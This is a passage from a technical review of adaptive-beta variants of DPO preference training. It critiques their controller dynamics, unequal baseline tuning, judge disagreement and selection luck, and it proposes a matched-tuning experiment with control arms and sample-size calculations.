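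The fast loop moves β much further. Chai doesn't specify how to compute H or its range, but if H lies between 0 and 1, the loop can multiply β by up to five from one batch to the next. If H measures uncertainty about which response is better, and 1 means complete uncertainty, every pair starts at H = 1 because every margin is initially zero. Training would then start at β = 0.5, and β would stay far above β_base in a short run with small margins.

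Unlike Ziegler and colleagues' controller, the slow loop does not limit its error term, so a KL divergence ten times the target would raise β_base by 9% in one step. Smoothing matters because single measurements from batches of four pairs are noisy. Chai's ablation is consistent with this: removing the smoothing lowered the win rate from 86% to 78%.

Removing the clipping lowered it to 80%, which is harder to explain. Clipping has no effect unless β_base reaches one of its limits. By the calculation above, β_base can reach the floor only if the KL divergence stays well below the target for at least 70 steps, and the ceiling only if the divergence stays far above the target. In the more plausible case, with β_base stuck at the floor, the slow loop would no longer control anything. The six-point drop may also be noise. Even with 200 prompts it would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and a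 single seed can't show how much results vary between training runs. Removing the fast loop also gave 80%, and removing the dead band made almost no difference.

### The wrong side of the KL peak

A KL-target controller assumes that raising β lowers the KL divergence. In Kruzhilov's sweep under plain SGD, this assumption fails at small β, below the value where the KL divergence peaks.

In that sweep, two values of β would produce a KL divergence of 0.5 per token, one between 0.001 and 0.002 and the other slightly above 0.01. Suppose a developer sets 0.5 as the target, starts at β = 0.001, where the KL divergence is 0.35, and applies the controller's rule after each complete run. The KL divergence is too low, so the rule lowers β. At β = 0.0005 the KL divergence is 0.04, even further below the target, so β keeps falling until it reaches its floor, with a policy that has barely learned anything.

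Starting at β = 0.002 also goes wrong at first. The KL divergence is 0.83, above the target of 0.5, so the rule raises β, but at 0.0025 the KL divergence is 1.00. The rule keeps raising β past the peak until the KL divergence falls to 0.5.

The general condition follows from looking at a small deviation from a β that meets the target. Let S be the slope of the KL divergence against log β at that point, and T the target. Each application of the rule multiplies the deviation in log β by

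1 + ηS/T.

To the right of the peak, S is negative, so the factor is below 1 and the deviation shrinks. To the left, S is positive, so the deviation grows and the controller moves away from the β it should settle on. A smaller η slows the growth but can't reverse it.

Chai's floor of 0.05 is well above the beta of about 0.003 where Kruzhilov's sweep peaks. But the location of the peak depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of the run, so the floor doesn't guarantee that the feedback has the right sign. In a long run with Adam, only betas far below the usual range are to the left of the peak.

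That protection is weaker in a 120-step run. Adam's average of squared gradients normally covers about 1,000 steps, so in a short run it gives roughly equal weight to every step so far. If β rises by 1% per step for 120 steps and the gradient is otherwise constant, the final update is about 1.5 times as large as it would be at a constant β. A slow loop that raises β when the KL divergence is too high would therefore also enlarge the updates, at least on pairs with small margins.

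### Results and their limits

Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and one random seed. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared the models' answers to 200 prompts from each of four datasets. The table shows DualLoop-DPO's win rates, combined over both judges.

| Test prompts | Against the untrained model | Against fixed beta | Against annealed beta |
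|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 87.0 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 84.8 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Sycophancy-Eval | 77.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| HH, judged for safety | 30.5 | 83.3 | 79.8 |

On HH, DualLoop-DPO did better than the other DPO versions but lost to the model it started from in more than two-thirds of comparisons. Chai acknowledges that all the DPO versions, including DualLoop-DPO, made the model worse on these safety prompts.

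The confidence intervals on UltraFeedback, about 3.3 points either way, are calculated as if the 400 verdicts were independent, but two judges gave those verdicts on the same 200 pairs of answers. The intervals also don't include variation between random seeds.

The win rates are also hard to reconcile. In Chai's preliminary test on 50 UltraFeedback prompts, the model trained with a fixed beta of 0.2 beat the untrained model 92% of the time according to GPT-4o-mini and 84% according to Gemini. If DualLoop-DPO beats that fixed-beta model 86% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model it should beat the untrained model about 98% of the time, but the measured figure is 87%. The preliminary test may have been too small, or the judges may be rewarding a feature that distinguishes DualLoop-DPO's answers from the others, such as length. Chai reports no length-controlled scores.

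The comparison with other adaptive methods depends heavily on the judge.

| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | 91.3 | 63.8 |
| ε-DPO | 91.0 | 63.9 |

Both judges prefer DualLoop-DPO, and a 64% win rate on 200 prompts is clearly above chance. But the judges must have disagreed on at least 27% of the prompts. Chai attributes such disagreement to style in near-ties. If that is right, a large share of the comparisons were near-ties, and GPT-4o-mini gave almost all of them to DualLoop-DPO. Over all the tests, the judges agreed 76.8% of the time, against about 63% expected by chance.

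The setup also puts the competing methods at a disadvantage. β-DPO averages margins over the batch, which here has only four pairs, or about three after filtering. ε-DPO changes its shared beta by at most 1% per step, and the 120-step runs give it about a quarter as long to adjust beta as Lee and colleagues' main runs did.

Chai's case for the fast loop assumes that an uncertain batch contains hard pairs rather than mislabelled ones. To check this, Chai had 90 prompts judged three times each and found that verdicts flipped about 7% of the time, regardless of entropy. This measures the judge's consistency, which is weak evidence of whether the training labels are correct. If a batch is uncertain because its labels are noisy, the fast loop makes the model learn more from the noise.

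The fixed-β baseline is weak too, because the best of the three values Chai tried (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2) was the highest. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found a much lower best value, 0.02, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and a β of 0.001 produced a degenerate model. That search extended well below and above its best value, so its optimum is better established, although the scores from 0.005 to 0.1 differed by little more than a point. Chai's short run may simply need a higher β, which DualLoop-DPO can supply. Its fast loop raises β to between 0.25 and 0.5, above every fixed value Chai tested, when H is close to 1 and β_base is between its floor and its starting value.

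## Whether the reported gains survive matched tuning

Chai's fixed-beta baseline got three trials, and the best was at the edge of the range. Other papers on adaptive beta have similar weaknesses. Each new method adds settings to DPO's, and its developers tend to use more runs to tune those settings than to tune the baseline. The extra runs raise the reported score partly by finding better settings, though these may only make up for a poor learning rate, and partly by luck, because developers keep the highest-scoring run.

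The second effect has a predictable size. Suppose several settings are equally good and their scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution. On average, the best of 3 is then 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 9 is 1.49 above, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. If the standard deviation is one point, a method that reports its best of nine runs beats a baseline that reports its best of three by an average of 0.64 points, although neither is better. Matched tuning removes this advantage because both methods get the same number of trials, the same learning-rate search and the same selection data.

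### How many trials each side got

The table covers the four methods with the most detailed experiments. ε-DPO has two rows because its two main tests tuned the baseline differently.

| Method and test | Trials for the new method | Trials for fixed-beta DPO | Learning rates tried | Data used for selection | DPO scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO on HH | 9 values of α and 5 filter shares | 1 (beta 0.1) | 1 | HH, with no separate selection set described | Rerun |
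| ε-DPO on chat benchmarks | 12 | Tuned in the SimPO paper (best beta 0.01) | 4 for ε-DPO | Not named | Copied |
| ε-DPO on HH | 4 starting betas | 4 betas | 1 | HH test prompts | Rerun |
| MADPO on TL;DR | 3 betas, then its other settings in sequence | 3 betas | 1 | A separate validation set | Rerun |
| SP²DPO on AlpacaEval 2 | 9 to 16 schedules per model | 3 betas | 1 | AlpacaEval 2 itself | Rerun |

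β-DPO's search is less of a problem than its size suggests. The headline runs used the default filter, which drops 20% of each batch, although other shares did better in the sweep. That leaves α, which sets how strongly beta reacts to the margin, as the main setting open to lucky selection. With 500 test prompts, the figure assumed earlier, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If all of that error differed from one α to the next, the best of nine values would gain about 3.3 points by luck. If only half of it did, the gain would be 1.6 points. The reported gains on HH range from 4.0 to 5.9 points, so luck could explain most of the smallest gain but not all of the others. Wu and colleagues also report that a changing beta beat a fixed one (α = 0) throughout the range they searched, which one lucky α wouldn't produce.

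The headline comparison for β-DPO includes no DPO run with a fixed beta below 0.1, although the sweep that motivated the method favoured low values. In that sweep, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's score by 9 points, more than the 5.9 points that β-DPO gained on the same model. A fixed beta of 0.05 or 0.03 might have matched β-DPO or done worse than 0.1, and these results don't show which.

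For the chat benchmarks, Lee and colleagues tried four learning rates with three values of ε. They started beta at 0.01, the value that the SimPO paper had found best for DPO, so ε-DPO had 12 trials on top of the baseline's own tuning. The search may still have been too narrow for ε-DPO, because the learning rate they chose on Mistral, 3 × 10⁻⁷, was the lowest they tried. On Llama they chose 7 × 10⁻⁷.

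On HH, DPO and ε-DPO were each tested with four betas at a single learning rate. Because both had the same number of trials, ε-DPO's win over the best DPO run is better evidence of a gain than its larger lead on the chat benchmarks, even though the grid was coarse.

### The cleanest selection procedure

MADPO has the best selection procedure of the four. Rho tried betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for every method and chose among them on a validation set. A full grid over all of MADPO's settings would have taken too much compute on a 7-billion-parameter model, so Rho tuned the extra settings of MADPO and β-DPO in sequence. For DPO, which has no extra settings, Rho tuned only beta. The 1,000 test posts played no part in the selection, so a lucky validation score could not inflate the final result.

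The single learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, may still have favoured MADPO. Rho set the small constant in Adam's denominator to 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the default. Adam stops cancelling the loss's leading factor of beta when beta falls below a threshold, which rises in proportion to that constant. Kruzhilov's two estimates of the threshold at the start of training, about 10⁻⁵ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, would become about 0.01 and 0.0007. The higher value is the lowest beta in Rho's grid. If it applied to Rho's model, DPO at a beta of 0.01 would have begun with steps of half the normal size and would have needed a higher learning rate. MADPO could avoid this handicap because it can widen the stopping margins of close pairs without lowering beta. The gradient logs from Rho's runs would show whether the handicap existed.

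Using one grid for every method also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. IPO's target margin is 1/(2β), so the three betas gave it targets of 50, 10 and 5, and its initial gradients are ten times larger at 0.01 than at 0.1. MADPO beat IPO by a net 65 to 68 points. A gap that wide suggests IPO needed a different grid or learning rate, and it is weak evidence of how good IPO is when properly tuned.

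### A baseline that differs by six points

Wu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used the SimPO paper's setup for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues trained their own baselines, while Lee and colleagues copied the SimPO paper's scores, so there are two sets of scores for what should be the same runs. All figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

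| Model and loss | Fixed beta, rerun by Wu and colleagues | Fixed beta, copied by Lee and colleagues | Difference | Batch-level beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 20.98 | 26.8 | −5.8 | 23.56 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 28.50 | 32.1 | −3.6 | 30.48 |
| Llama-3, DPO | 40.44 | 40.3 | +0.1 | 43.38 |
| Llama-3, SimPO | 44.38 | 44.7 | −0.3 | 46.03 |

The Llama scores agree to within 0.3 points, but the Mistral scores don't. On Mistral, β-DPO gains 2.6 points over its own DPO baseline but is still 3.2 points below the copied DPO score. SimPO with a batch-level beta is also below the copied score for plain SimPO. DPO's raw win rate has the same shortfall, at 21.6% in one paper and 24.9% in the other.

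The two setups nearly match as described. Lee and colleagues name the exact checkpoint, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and the preference pairs that the SimPO researchers released for it. Wu and colleagues say that all their settings follow SimPO, but they name UltraChat-200k, a collection of instructional conversations, as the training data. SimPO's pairs come from UltraFeedback prompts. Wu and colleagues probably misnamed the data, because the Llama scores agree so closely. Both losses fell short on Mistral, so a bad beta for DPO can't be the whole cause. The learning rate may have suited Llama but been too high for Mistral, since Lee and colleagues' search ended with a much lower rate for Mistral. This is a guess, and a different checkpoint would also explain the pattern.

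The comparison in Wu and colleagues' table is fair in that both Mistral runs used the same recipe, but that recipe left DPO almost six points short of what the same loss reached elsewhere. The 2.6-point gain could therefore mean that a changing beta partly repairs a bad setup, which a better learning rate might repair more simply. The Llama result, a 2.9-point gain for β-DPO, is stronger because two groups' baselines agree. But with 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 40% is at most about 2.4 points if the errors are independent, so the gain is suggestive at best.

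In a third paper, He et al. reached 32.57% on Mistral with fixed-beta DPO, starting from the later v0.3 checkpoint and training on the original UltraFeedback pairs. Reported scores for DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct are therefore about 21%, 27% and 33%. This 12-point range is more than four times β-DPO's gain on the model and also exceeds ε-DPO's 8.8-point lead.

### What copying a score leaves out

Copying baseline scores saves computation, but it assumes that the judge and the test code haven't changed since. He and colleagues warn that providers can upgrade a model without announcing it or changing its name, and that benchmark templates and default judges also change. They therefore recommend recording the judge's exact identifier and the benchmark code version. If the judge had started scoring long or well-formatted answers higher between the SimPO and ε-DPO tests, every ε-DPO score would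 have risen relative to the copied scores.

Rerunning DPO once would have revealed such a change. Each of Lee and colleagues' runs on these benchmarks took less than two hours on 16 GPUs, so the rerun would have needed at most 32 GPU-hours plus one round of judging. Their table also takes its β-DPO and TR-DPO scores from those methods' own papers, so it includes results from two more sets of training runs and judging sessions.

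Luck alone is unlikely to explain ε-DPO's leads of 8.8 points on Mistral and 6.1 on Llama. The best of 12 equally good settings is expected to score 1.63 standard deviations above their average, which would add only 2.8 points even if the full sampling error of 1.7 points varied independently between settings. A difference in setup could add more, as the Mistral scores show. When Lee and colleagues moved to Qwen2.5 and reused each method's best Llama settings, ε-DPO's lead over DPO shrank to 0.9 points, which is well within the noise. This comparison is closer to matched tuning than the main table because neither method got a new search.

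### The closest thing to a matched test

He and colleagues trained every baseline themselves, on the same data as SP²DPO, and tuned DPO's beta for each model. They also included a control in which each pair got a random beta between 0.03 and 0.3, fixed for the whole run. The table lists SP²DPO with its default schedule, which combines all the annotators' ratings, and with its best schedule, the one that scored highest on each model. The scores are length-controlled win rates.

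| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.81 | 38.96 | 13.68 | 30.65 |
| Random per-pair beta | 6.02 | 39.35 | not run | 32.02 |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 7.45 | 40.59 | 31.26 | 34.80 |
| DPO, beta 0.3 | 5.14 | 41.08 | 32.57 | 34.46 |
| DPO, beta 0.5 | 5.43 | 40.58 | 31.11 | 33.55 |
| SP²DPO, default schedule | 6.82 | 41.02 | not run | 34.19 |
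| SP²DPO, best schedule | 7.55 | 42.15 | 31.23 | 34.19 |

The default schedule scored below tuned DPO on all three models where He and colleagues ran it, by 0.63, 0.06 and 0.61 points. The best schedule beat tuned DPO by 0.10 points on Qwen3 and 1.07 on Gemma, but trailed it by 1.34 on Mistral and 0.61 on Llama. The Qwen3 gain amounts to less than one win on a test of 805 prompts. On Mistral, the best of nine semantic schedules beat only the worst of the three fixed betas, by 0.12 points.

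The comparison with tuned DPO is slightly unfair to the default schedule, because the DPO score is the best of three runs and the schedule involves no selection. It is fairer to compare the schedule with DPO at a beta of 0.1, the usual default, which a developer would choose without any search. That run scored about 0.6 points higher than the default schedule on Qwen3 and on Llama, and 0.4 lower on Gemma. So on these models, the default schedule used about 540,000 ratings from commercial models and scored roughly the same as DPO at its standard setting.

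He and colleagues present SP²DPO as a way to avoid tuning beta separately for each model. The default schedule does this with no clear loss in quality. The best-schedule row still relies on tuning for each model, with 13 training runs on Qwen3, 16 on Gemma, 9 on Mistral and 16 on Llama. The paper's appendix describes the search as three configurations per model, the same number as for DPO, but its full results include all of these runs. He and colleagues chose both the beta for DPO and the best schedule by AlpacaEval 2 score, then reported the same scores as the final result.

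DPO did best on Qwen3 and Llama at a beta of 0.1, the lowest value tried for it, while SP²DPO's betas go down to 0.03. A DPO run at 0.05 or 0.03 might have scored higher, especially on Qwen3, where the score fell from 7.45 at 0.1 to 5.14 at 0.3.

SP²DPO had a noticeable lead only on Gemma, where it was 1.07 points ahead. The paper says that all methods used the same batch settings, but its appendix lists two gradient accumulation steps for DPO on Gemma and four for SP²DPO. With four steps, the model gets half as many updates, each averaged over twice as many pairs, so the larger batch may explain part of the lead.

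The result also depends on whether the win rate is length-controlled. On the raw win rate, the best schedule lost to tuned DPO on Qwen3 (18.01% against 18.89%) and beat it on Mistral (27.76% against 26.77%). The length-controlled results were the opposite on both models. The schedule beat tuned DPO on both measures only on Gemma, and even there DPO at a beta of 0.1 had a higher raw win rate than the schedule (55.84% against 55.59%).

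### Random betas and informed ones

The random control tests whether the annotators' ratings carry useful information. Random betas scored below the default schedule on all three models, by 0.80, 1.67 and 2.17 points, and below tuned DPO by 1.43 to 2.78. Varying beta at random therefore seems to hurt, and using the ratings to set it recovers most of the loss.

The evidence is thin, however, because He and colleagues drew the random betas with only one seed. On every model, the random run scored within the range of the semantic schedules. On Gemma, for example, it scored 39.35%, and the semantic schedules scored between 39.20% and 42.15%. The random betas average 0.165, and the annotators' ratings may have a different average, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of meaning.

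On Qwen3, the run with random betas would look like the best of the three methods if only the raw win rate were reported. It raised that rate from 16.65% to 19.25%, more than tuned DPO or the best semantic schedule did, but its length-controlled score rose much less.

### How far luck explains the best schedules

The spread of the semantic schedules' scores gives an estimate of how much picking the best of many runs raises the reported result. The table compares each model's best schedule with the average over all its schedules. The last column gives the expected lead of the best run over the average if all the runs were draws from one normal distribution with the measured spread. The Mistral figures exclude one schedule that scored almost nine points below the others.

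| Model | Schedules | Average score | Standard deviation | Lead of the best run | Lead expected from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13 | 6.60 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 41.08 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 29.60 | 1.03 | 1.64 | 1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 32.69 | 0.79 | 1.51 | 1.39 |

No group's best result stands out from the rest of its group. On Gemma, the average semantic schedule scored 41.08%, the same as tuned DPO to two decimal places, so the best schedule's whole 1.07-point lead comes from choosing the best of 16. On Llama, even the average of the three fixed betas (34.27%) was higher than the best semantic schedule.

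These figures can't separate luck from real differences between schedules, because both widen the spread. A better check is whether a schedule that wins on one model also does well on the others. The Qwen3 winner scored 0.02 points below the average schedule on Gemma, 0.35 above on Mistral and 0.63 below on Llama. Over all 11 such comparisons, the four winners scored about 0.1 points below average, so their advantage did not carry over. If the best schedule does depend on the model, finding it takes a separate search for each model, which the method was supposed to avoid.

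The sampling error is also too large for this evidence to distinguish SP²DPO from tuned DPO. With 805 prompts, the standard error is up to 1.7 points for a score near 40% and up to 0.9 points for a score near 7%. If the two scores in each comparison are treated as independent, no gap between SP²DPO and tuned DPO exceeds 0.6 standard errors. The true error of a difference is probably smaller, because both models answer the same prompts and hard prompts lower both scores. The spread between schedules, 0.6 to 1.0 points, suggests that two equally good runs would commonly differ by about a point.

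### Two settings with the same loss and very different scores

The audit mostly lists a single value for the learning rate. An experiment by Kruzhilov shows how much searching over it could matter. He trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO and plain SGD, in two runs with the same product of beta and learning rate. One run used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used 0.02 and 0.0005.

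From the first epoch, the two validation losses, averaged over four seeds, differed by at most 0.005. After six epochs they were 0.5210 and 0.5219. But the run with the lower beta had moved about three times as far from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.81 per token against 0.28. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. Kruzhilov used Qwen2.5-14B as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, so this gap isn't strictly comparable with the scores above. Even so, it is larger than any AlpacaEval 2 gain over fixed-beta DPO reported for the four methods in the audit.

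The DPO loss depends only on βΔ, the product of beta and a pair's margin. Under SGD, a pair's push on its margin is proportional to the learning rate times β·σ(−βΔ). If two runs have different betas but the same product of beta and learning rate, the push falls to any given size at the same βΔ in both. Both runs therefore slow down at about the same βΔ, and so at about the same loss, but their margins differ. A βΔ of 2 means a margin of 200 at a beta of 0.01 and 100 at a beta of 0.02.

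Three similar pairs of runs show that the effect is common but varies in size.

| Data and model | Beta and learning rate, first run | Beta and learning rate, second run | Largest gap in validation loss | Ratio of KL divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.003 | about 10 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01, 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.03, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.008 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
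| HH, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005, 3 × 10⁻³ | 0.015, 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.030 | 1.8 to 3.1 |

On HH, the two loss curves stayed apart for much of training. Both models moved very far from the reference policy, and the effect of the higher-beta run's faster start had not fully disappeared.

A developer who picks beta by validation loss would therefore see no reason to prefer either of these settings. The loss can even rank betas in the wrong order. In a sweep with AdamW and the normalised loss, the run with a beta of 0.015 learned least but had the lowest standard DPO loss on validation data. A run with a beta of zero moved much further, but its standard loss stayed at log 2, about 0.69, because the loss is then the same for every margin.

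Most published DPO runs use Adam, which cancels the leading beta, so the two loss curves would probably no longer coincide. But the first run would still end up further from the reference, because it would take larger steps and its lower beta would keep pairs contributing to the gradient for longer. A sweep of beta at one learning rate may miss the best combination of the two by a wide margin. All four methods in the audit were compared with DPO at a single learning rate in at least one main test. A changing beta alters how far the policy moves, so part of its gain could come from correcting a learning rate that was too high or too low.

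### Reruns by other researchers

Developers have an interest in their own method doing well, so results from other groups are stronger evidence. Several papers in this report rerun another group's method, but each comes from researchers proposing a rival, who had less reason to tune the older method carefully.

The most favourable rerun is Rho's test on TL;DR, where β-DPO did much better against MADPO than fixed-beta DPO did. The configuration was poor for β-DPO, with two pairs on each device at a time and gradients accumulated over 16 such steps. Unless the code pooled the margins, each beta came from the average of two pairs or fewer, which is close to the per-pair rule that failed in Wu and colleagues' own test. Lee and colleagues also criticise β-DPO for depending on the micro-batch size. β-DPO's lead over DPO may therefore come mostly from its filter. β-DPO was also tuned more than DPO,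 since Rho searched its extra settings as well as the three betas.

Qu and colleagues' test was less favourable to ε-DPO, which scored barely above DPO from a starting beta of 0.8. ε-DPO changes beta by about 1% per step, so it would need most of a 480-step run to bring 0.8 down to 0.01, even if every pair counted toward lowering it. The test shows that ε-DPO can't make up for a very bad starting value in a run of that length, but it doesn't cover starts near the best fixed beta, where Lee and colleagues report their gains.

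Chai's 120-step runs compare β-DPO and ε-DPO with fixed-beta DPO only indirectly, through each method's results against DualLoop-DPO. Fixed-beta DPO lost about 86% of those comparisons, while β-DPO and ε-DPO each lost about 78%. Both did slightly better than fixed beta, but the difference is far smaller than the disagreement between Chai's two judges.

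## How to test an adaptive beta against a fixed one

Matched tuning can show that an adaptive method beats a fixed beta, but not that adapting beta caused the improvement. An adaptive run also changes the average beta, the size of the updates and how much each pair counts, and a simpler method could copy any of these changes. The experiment therefore needs several control arms (an arm is one training method with all its runs), each copying one part of what the adaptive method does.

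### Six control arms

| Control arm | What a tie with the adaptive run would show |
|---|---|
| Fixed beta, tuned jointly with the learning rate | Careful tuning does as well as adapting |
| Fixed beta equal to the adaptive run's average | The method only found a better level of beta |
| Replay of the adaptive run's shared beta, the same for every pair | A schedule does as well |
| The same per-pair betas, shuffled among pairs | It doesn't matter which pair gets which beta |
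| Fixed beta, with a loss weight that gives each pair the same first push | Reweighting the pairs is enough |
| The adaptive betas in the normalised loss | Beta's effect on step size adds nothing |

For the second arm, an average beta weighted by each step's learning rate is fairer than a plain average over steps, because steps with a higher learning rate move the model more. For example, if beta falls by a constant percentage per step from 0.01 to 0.0034 over a run, as ε-DPO's shared beta may do, the plain average is 0.0061. If the learning rate also follows a cosine decay to zero, the weighted average is 0.0074.

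In the replay arm, ordinary DPO uses the shared beta saved at each step of the adaptive run. For a method like ε-DPO, this keeps beta's drift over time and removes the differences between pairs. β-DPO already uses one beta per batch, so a replay with the same seed and data order would only reproduce the original run. The replay should use a different data order, so that it applies each beta to a batch it wasn't computed for.

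The shuffled arm keeps the average and spread of the betas. The random control in He et al. drew new betas from a uniform distribution, which could change both. If the method computes betas during training, the experimenter should save them from the adaptive run and shuffle them within each batch. Recomputing the betas on the model trained with shuffled ones would give different values, because that model's margins would differ.

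The last two controls separate beta's two effects on the gradient. The table compares the clear and doubtful pairs from the SP²DPO example, which have betas of 0.2244 and 0.0705. It shows the clear pair's push as a multiple of the doubtful pair's when both have the same margin.

| Arm | Δ = 0 | Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed beta | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed beta with loss weights | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Per-pair betas, normalised loss | 1 | 0.06 |
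| Per-pair betas, ordinary loss | 3.2 | 0.18 |

The loss weights reproduce the adaptive method's larger early gradient on a pair without changing the pair's stopping margin. The normalised loss keeps the stopping margin that the adaptive beta sets but removes the larger gradient. If the adaptive method beats a fixed beta and only the loss-weight arm matches it, the gain comes from weighting some pairs more heavily, and the developer can get it with a fixed beta.

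Under β-DPO and ε-DPO, all margins are zero at the first step, so every pair starts with the same beta, and a weight matched at that step would be 1 for every pair. For these methods, the weight has to change during training and equal each pair's current beta divided by the base value.

Every fixed-beta control for β-DPO should also keep β-DPO's filter, or the comparison will measure the filter's effect along with the effect of adapting beta. Wu and colleagues included such a control in their tests, with the filter on and beta fixed at 0.1.

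### Which arms researchers have run

The published comparisons cover only part of this list. None of the papers on β-DPO, ε-DPO, MADPO and SP²DPO reports training its own fixed-beta baseline over a joint grid of beta and learning rate. The β-DPO and ε-DPO papers also leave out the average-beta and replay arms. Qu and colleagues' planned schedules come closest to a replay, but they match the feedback run only in their start and end values.

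He et al. proved that per-pair betas differ from loss weights, but their experiments compare SP²DPO only with fixed and random betas. Kruzhilov trained with the normalised loss only at fixed betas. Khorasani et al. probably have the cleanest existing control, a version that uses the same scale for every prompt. Lee et al. compared win rates against measured KL divergence at four starting betas.

### A budget of 16 trials per arm

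Each arm gets a 4 × 4 grid of betas and learning rates. Reasonable values for full fine-tuning with Adam would be betas of 0.005, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.32 and learning rates of 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. For the adaptive arm, the four betas are starting values, and the method's other settings stay at their published defaults. Any tuning of those settings has to fit within the same 16 trials. SP²DPO has no starting beta, so its grid would instead use four factors, each multiplying the whole set of betas.

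The average, replay, shuffled and loss-weight arms take their betas from the adaptive run in the same cell of the grid. If any arm does best at the edge of the grid, every arm should get an extra row or column beyond that edge.

Selection uses 800 prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the final test. A judge compares each run's answers with those of the starting model, and the run with the highest win rate in each arm becomes that arm's finalist. The DPO loss can't be used to choose between betas, because runs with matching losses had very different win rates. Kruzhilov also evaluated the loss on held-out pairs with beta set to 1 for every run, which makes the values comparable. But this loss was lowest at betas of 0.0025 and 0.003, where the policy had moved furthest from the reference, so a low value mostly reflects large margins.

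The experimenter then retrains each finalist with six new seeds, using the same seeds and data order in every arm. The total for the adaptive arm and six controls is:

- 7 arms × 16 trials = 112 search runs
- 7 finalists × 6 seeds = 42 final runs

Lee and colleagues' runs took at most 32 GPU-hours each. At that rate, the 154 runs would take just under 5,000 GPU-hours. A smaller version with only the adaptive arm, the jointly tuned fixed beta and the replay needs 66 runs, or about 2,100 GPU-hours. It would answer the two most important questions, whether the method beats a well-tuned fixed beta and whether it beats a schedule.

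Testing the two arms takes at least six seeds if the result is to reach p < 0.05 on the test Kruzhilov used. That test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the differences between runs paired by seed. Even if one arm wins every time, the lowest two-sided p-value it can give is 0.125 with four pairs and 0.031 with six.

Six seeds per arm may still be too few. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, the length-controlled win rate had a standard deviation over eight seeds of 2.4 points for ordinary DPO and 1.4 for the normalised loss. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, six seeds per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point difference (80% power). With 2.4 points, the same power takes about 11 seeds per arm.

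### Equal KL as well as best score

A developer can choose between the methods by comparing each arm's best score. A second comparison, at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, shows whether the adaptive method achieves a higher win rate. The 16 search runs already provide the data for this comparison, because each gives one KL value and one win rate.

Suppose the best adaptive run wins 55% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 0.4 per token. One fixed-beta run wins 52% at a KL of 0.3, and the best fixed-beta run wins 54% at 0.5. Interpolating between them gives 53% at 0.4. The adaptive method therefore leads by one point when comparing best scores and by two points at equal KL. If it led on best score but tied at equal KL, it would only have moved further from the reference model, which a different fixed beta could also do.

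The KL divergence should be averaged over the trained model's own responses, as in the objective from which DPO is derived. Kruzhilov sampled eight responses to each of 256 held-out prompts and averaged log(π/π_ref). This works well for policies that have moved some distance from the reference. At a beta of 0.01, the mean over four seeds was 0.540 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The estimate is less reliable close to the reference. For one run with a beta of 0.1, it was −0.0033 after the first epoch, although a true KL divergence can't be negative. Comparisons at very small KL values therefore need more samples.

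### How many prompts

In the final test, a judge compares the adaptive model's answers directly with the control's. If the two are equally good, the adaptive model wins 50% of the time. The number of prompts needed to detect a true win rate p, at the 5% level with 80% power, is

n = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1−p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For p = 0.53, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40, and (1.40/0.03)² is about 2,200.

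| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |

A 53% win rate is a realistic target for the test to detect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, β-DPO's length-controlled gain on Llama-3 implies that it wins 53.0% of direct comparisons with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which is only enough to detect a win rate of about 55%. In Kruzhilov's data splits, HelpSteer3 has 1,920 held-out pairs and UltraFeedback has 1,997, so both would need a larger held-out set. HH has 8,492, which is enough for both selection and testing.

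Comparing two models through a shared baseline is less efficient than comparing them directly, because both win rates contain sampling error. If those errors were independent, detecting a three-point difference between win rates near 50% would take about 4,400 prompts.

Adding a second judge doesn't double the sample. The result depends on which prompts the test happens to include and which answers the models happen to give, and both judges see the same ones. If ρ is the correlation between their verdicts, n prompts with two judges are worth

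2n / (1 + ρ)

independent verdicts. At ρ = 0 that is 2n, and at ρ = 1 it is n. The agreement between Chai's two judges implies a correlation of about 0.37. At that correlation, 805 prompts with two judges are worth about 1,180 verdicts, not 1,610. A second judge also can't remove a bias that both share, such as a preference for long answers.

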